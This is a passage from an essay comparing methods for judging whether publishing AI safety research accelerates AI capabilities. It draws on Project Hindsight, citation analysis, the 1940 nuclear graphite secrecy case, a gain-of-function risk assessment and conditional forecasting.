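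Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* that improvements came mostly from many innovations working together. Only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system. The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science was applied; only two events, or 0.3%, were basic research, done without a practical aim.

Critics thought the study had not looked back far enough, because it counted only advances from the 20 years before each system, and basic research can take longer than that to become useful. The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), with no 20-year limit. TRACES concluded that technology depends on a broad base of knowledge, of which earlier basic science is a necessary part.

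Suppose a technology depends on six engineering advances from the past 20 years and four scientific discoveries from 30 to 50 years ago. A study that looked back 20 years would attribute none of the advances to science, while one that looked back 50 years would attribute 40% of them to science, even though both counted correctly. The length of time explains only part of the disagreement between the two American studies, because TRACES also included many civilian technologies and the researchers classified events differently.

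Another problem was that Hindsight counted all events equally. One of its two basic-science events was the invention of the transistor, without which modern computers and many of the weapons would have been impossible, but it counted as only one of about 700 events. A count of safety papers that contributed to a new language model could mislead in the same way, since one paper could matter more than all the others together.

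Anyone tracing a chatbot back to safety research would also have to choose how far back to look. A five-year search from ChatGPT would find GPT-3 but miss the first RLHF work of 2017. A much longer search would also find probability theory, Soares's example of an abstract idea with important later uses. A study that covers too short a period would therefore tend to miss the effects of the most abstract research, whether good or bad.

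A further difficulty is that tracing successes backwards can show that research contributed to a technology, but showing how much difference it made requires a comparison. If a researcher traces ten powerful AI systems back and finds that three of them each drew on an interpretability paper, the researcher still doesn't know how risky it is to publish one, because those three papers might be among 30 or among 3,000. The researcher also can't tell whether engineers would have found the same idea elsewhere a month later.

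### Following citations forwards

Citation tracing works in the other direction. It starts with a set of safety papers, including ones that led nowhere, and counts how many of the later papers citing them improved AI capabilities. So far, people in this debate have mostly argued from single cases such as the H3 language model. A systematic count would show whether H3 was unusual.

Citations are easy to count, but authors cite papers for different reasons. An author may cite a paper because the work depended on it, because a reviewer asked, or just to show that others have studied the subject. Someone therefore has to read the sentences around the citations. Suppose 200 interpretability papers have 3,000 citations from capabilities papers. Researchers read a random 100 of these citations and find four where the authors say they used a method or idea from the earlier work. The best estimate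 is then 120 such uses among all 3,000, but with only four in the sample, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 30 to 300.

The researchers would also need a comparison group, such as 200 papers of similar age and prominence by people with no interest in safety. If capabilities researchers use those papers five times as often as the safety papers, that would be some evidence that safety research has relatively small side effects, but weaker evidence if the safety papers were less useful for everything. So the researchers should also count uses by later safety papers, which would give them something like the ratio of safety to capabilities progress that Guest and colleagues want to be high.

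Tracing citations can test whether published techniques spread to other published work. It misses engineers who use an idea inside a company and never write about it, which may be the most common kind of use now that companies keep so much secret. It also misses every effect on investors, regulators and public opinion. And a citation doesn't show what would have happened without the cited paper.

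### A secret measurement in 1940

When a causal link depends on a particular decision, the best evidence may be what the people involved wrote at the time. Historians and social scientists test such links by process tracing, which means breaking a causal story into steps, working out what evidence each step should have left, and checking whether a rival explanation fits that evidence better. The three signs the METR researcher proposed for judging the time horizon chart are a simple version of this method.

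People who want to withhold dangerous research often cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep work on nuclear chain reactions from Nazi Germany. The usual story is that American physicists kept one measurement secret, German physicists got it wrong, and Germany never built a working reactor. This story is a good test case because it has enough steps to examine and enough documents survive to check them.

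Szilard first tried in February 1939, when he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris suggesting that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. Joliot's team published anyway. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), they doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. They also thought the news was already out. Their telegram mentioned an American press release about related work, and a later release had wrongly claimed that it reported the same discovery as theirs. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives a slightly different reason, which is that an American journal had published a letter before everyone joined the agreement. The telegram is better evidence of what the French were thinking, because they wrote it when they made the decision.

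In April 1939 a French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting uranium atom releases. Weart says this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One warned the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Official research followed in both countries. This is a fairly well-documented case of a publication drawing attention to a dangerous technology. But fission was already public knowledge, and newspapers had begun to write about atomic weapons, so physicists might soon have alerted their governments anyway.

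To keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium, a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it was very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

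Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the German part of this story. They compared the measurements from both countries with modern calculations. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, where a lower number is better for a reactor:

| Date | Who | What they found or predicted | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | Werner Heisenberg, Germany | A prediction for pure carbon | 3.0 |
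| 1940 | Karl-Heinz Höcker, Germany | The most a reactor could tolerate | 7.8 |
| April 1940 | Anderson and Fermi, US | A measurement of carbon, kept secret | 3.0 |
| January 1941 | Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, Germany | German graphite | 9.2 |
| January 1941 | Bothe and Jensen, Germany | Carbon, after subtracting known impurities | 7.5 |
| Modern calculation | Park and colleagues | Pure carbon | about 3.2 |
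| Modern correction | Park and colleagues | Bothe's German graphite | 7.7 |

Heisenberg had therefore already predicted the figure that the Americans kept secret. Park and colleagues add that Fermi's measurement was probably right only because of errors in his experiment. When Fermi's colleagues repeated it in 1942, they got 4.9. Still, the Germans would have given more weight to a measurement from Fermi than to a prediction, and its publication would have given them reason to suspect that Bothe's graphite contained something else that absorbed neutrons.

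But German physicists learned that without Fermi, when Wilhelm Hanle found boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, in the graphite in April 1941. In its February 1942 review of the project, the German army acknowledged the boron but said purer carbon was practically impossible to make. This review is the strongest evidence against the usual story, because the army gave up graphite after hearing about the mistake that supposedly explains its decision. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany lacked the materials. American companies could use an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of every kind of coke and needed it for steel. The army also doubted that the research would produce anything in time for the war.

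The question remains open because few records survive from the company that made the German graphite, and in 1947 one of its managers claimed that it could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. An earlier warning might have led someone to look for it. Weart also thinks the secret affected other countries. Soviet and British physicists didn't take carbon seriously at first, so secrecy may have held back an ally as well. Germany's own secrecy had a drawback too. The army shared reports only with those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly what Hanle had found.

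The evidence is therefore better for the effect of publishing in 1939 than of secrecy in 1940. The 1939 paper made governments pay attention, while the 1940 figure would have given German physicists a technical fact they could hardly use. In AI, a result that convinces investors may also matter more than a technique that only a few companies have the computing power to use. One wartime case can't establish that, but it gives a reason to look for both effects.

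The history of fission research shows how hard it is for researchers to recognise a dangerous result. In 1940 a Princeton physicist agreed to hold back a paper describing how a reactor could produce plutonium, which is an easier route to a bomb. A few weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't realised it was related to fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit set up a committee that reviewed American papers on fission before journals printed them. A committee like this can catch dangers that researchers miss, as long as at least one of its members recognises them.

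Process tracing needs records, and it can take decades to get them. American troops captured hundreds of German reports in 1945, but historians still disagree about what they mean. For AI, the equivalent records would be company messages, budgets and meeting minutes. Ngo's account of DeepMind and OpenAI relies largely on memory and interviews, and many stories about the German reactor began the same way. After the war, for example, Heisenberg blamed Bothe for leaving air gaps between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption, so the gaps can't have been there.

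### Counting risks and benefits in biology

When several links matter, someone has to combine them. Biologists have more experience of this than AI researchers, because some of their experiments could start a pandemic. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous strains might arise. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The National Institutes of Health then hired the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits.

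*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. Gryphon estimated the risk of laboratory accidents numerically, used a partly numerical method for deliberate misuse, such as theft by terrorists, and assessed the benefits separately. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) had presented the same division in a progress report months earlier, so it was part of the design and not a reaction to the results.

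Gryphon compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the total risk of each. It had little choice, because too little was known about accidents in laboratories. A simple model shows why a comparison needs less information. The expected number of deaths each year is

chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts an outbreak × deaths in an outbreak.

Suppose a modified virus is twice as likely to start an outbreak, which would then kill three times as many people. Its risk is six times that of the natural virus, however often laboratory workers become infected. But the decision may depend on how often they do:

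| Chance of a laboratory infection each year | Expected deaths, natural virus | Expected deaths, modified virus | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that an infection with the natural virus has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. The ratio is six in both cases, but if the research leads to a vaccine that saves five lives a year, it does far more harm than good in one case and more good than harm in the other.

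The result also depends on which natural virus is used for comparison. In February 2016, Casagrande listed the use of the 1918 influenza strain as a topic for a talk about the study's gaps. If that strain were twelve times as risky as the natural virus in the example, the modified virus would look half as dangerous as a natural one instead of six times as dangerous. An assessment of AI research would face the same problem, because a new training method might look risky compared with what the public already knows but harmless compared with what three companies are already doing in private.

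Gryphon put numbers on risks but described benefits in words, so nobody could simply subtract one from the other. This was probably better than inventing a number for the value of a scientific insight, but readers may give more weight to a harm with a number attached than to a benefit described in words. In AI safety, the benefits are often easier to measure than the risks, so the imbalance usually favors the benefits. The X-risk sheet avoids this by having both described in words, but the descriptions give little idea of how large either is.

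The judgement about values also stayed separate. According to NSABB (2016), a report by the board that advises the US government on biosecurity, the National Institutes of Health commissioned a separate ethical analysis, and the board itself had to recommend how to evaluate proposed experiments. This separation helps because two people can agree with an estimate of the risk and still disagree about who should bear it.

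A formal assessment can also become too large for outsiders to check. Gryphon's report was about a thousand pages long. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complains that he had less than a month to comment before a board meeting, and he covers only the chapter on accidents. A short estimate like A × B × C is much cruder, but anyone can see which parts are guesses and replace them.

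Assessments of this kind mainly show which links matter most, rather than testing them. In the example, a better estimate of how often laboratory workers become infected could reverse the decision, and people could collect the data for it. The estimates that convert extra AI investment into weeks of acceleration could be used in the same way, to find which guess is most worth replacing with a measurement.

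### Forecasts with and without publication

For reactions that haven't happened yet, there may be nothing to use except judgement. People can at least collect it carefully. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether publishing a method would help its competitors. It could ask a group of forecasters as follows:

1. Choose an outcome that someone can check, with a deadline, such as whether two other companies report using the method within 18 months.
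2. Describe two futures that are identical until the day of the decision. In one the team publishes, and in the other it doesn't.
3. Ask each forecaster privately for the probability of the outcome in both futures, with reasons.
4. Let the forecasters read one another's reasons and revise their answers.
5. Report how far apart they are as well as the average.

Forecasters can privately estimate how likely an outcome is if the research is published and if it isn't. Answering privately keeps the most senior person from influencing everyone else's answers, and estimating both cases keeps forecasters from attributing to publication what would have happened anyway. If the average forecast is 40% with publication and 30% without it, the forecasters think publishing raises the chance by 10 percentage points.

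The argument between Christiano and his critic over ChatGPT had some of these features, although nobody organised it. Their reasons for disagreeing were more useful than the average of their two estimates, about seven weeks, which neither of them believed. A structured exercise would cover each point of disagreement separately and include people who hadn't already defended a position in public.

Even a good conditional forecast may not measure a paper's effect on risk, because the decision to publish and the risk can both depend on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the field is equally likely to be moving fast or slowly. The chance of dangerous AI by some date is 40% if it is moving fast and 10% if it is moving slowly, whether or not the team publishes its paper. But the team publishes 80% of the time when the field is moving fast, because it fears that someone else will publish first,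 and only 20% of the time when it is moving slowly.

A forecaster who doesn't know how fast the field is moving should then give dangerous AI a 34% chance if the team publishes and a 16% chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct. They differ by 18 points because publication is a sign that the field is moving fast, even though publication itself has no effect. The same problem could hide a real effect. If the team published only when it had good reason to think a method was harmless, publication would be a sign of safety, and could seem to reduce the risk of harm even if it slightly increased it.

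The team can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether it publishes. A coin toss reveals nothing about the field, so in the example both forecasts should be 25%. Forecasters may find this hard to imagine, and may still think about why a real team would publish. For minor results, the team could actually toss a coin. It could also tell forecasters everything it knows about the state of the field, so that its decision reveals less.

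Such forecasts are difficult to check because only one of the two futures happens. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 30% chance with publication and 28% without it, and the team publishes, nobody learns whether 28% was right. Reliably confirming a two-point difference would require roughly 8,000 similar decisions in each group. Forecasts are therefore more useful for larger and nearer effects, such as whether a competitor will adopt a method, than for a single paper's effect on the date of AGI. Forecasters who do well on the near questions may deserve more trust on the distant ones, but that is an assumption, and DiGiovanni would reject it for the far future.

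### Matching methods to links

A researcher who wants to judge a whole route can combine these methods, using each where it works best. For a new interpretability method, she might follow citations to see how often capabilities researchers use similar work, trace how one company decided to adopt an earlier method, and ask forecasters whether competitors will adopt hers. She would still have to judge how a faster competitor would affect the chance of a catastrophe.

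| Method | Link it can test | Case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | From training text to a model's behaviour | Tice and colleagues on writing about AI | Small models and synthetic documents may be a poor guide to real papers |
| Tracing backwards | From past research to a finished technology | Project Hindsight and TRACES | The answer depends on how far back one looks, and someone else might have done the research |
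| Citation tracing | From a paper to later published work | H3's debt to Anthropic, as a single example | It misses secret use and effects on money or opinion |
| Process tracing | From a piece of information to a particular decision | Szilard's graphite secret | It needs private records, and one case may be unusual |
| Formal risk and benefit assessment | None by itself, but it combines estimates for several links | Gryphon's study of gain-of-function research | Missing data, and benefits that are hard to compare with risks |
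| Conditional forecast | From publication to reactions that haven't happened yet | Christiano and his critic on ChatGPT, informally | The decision to publish may be a sign of other causes |
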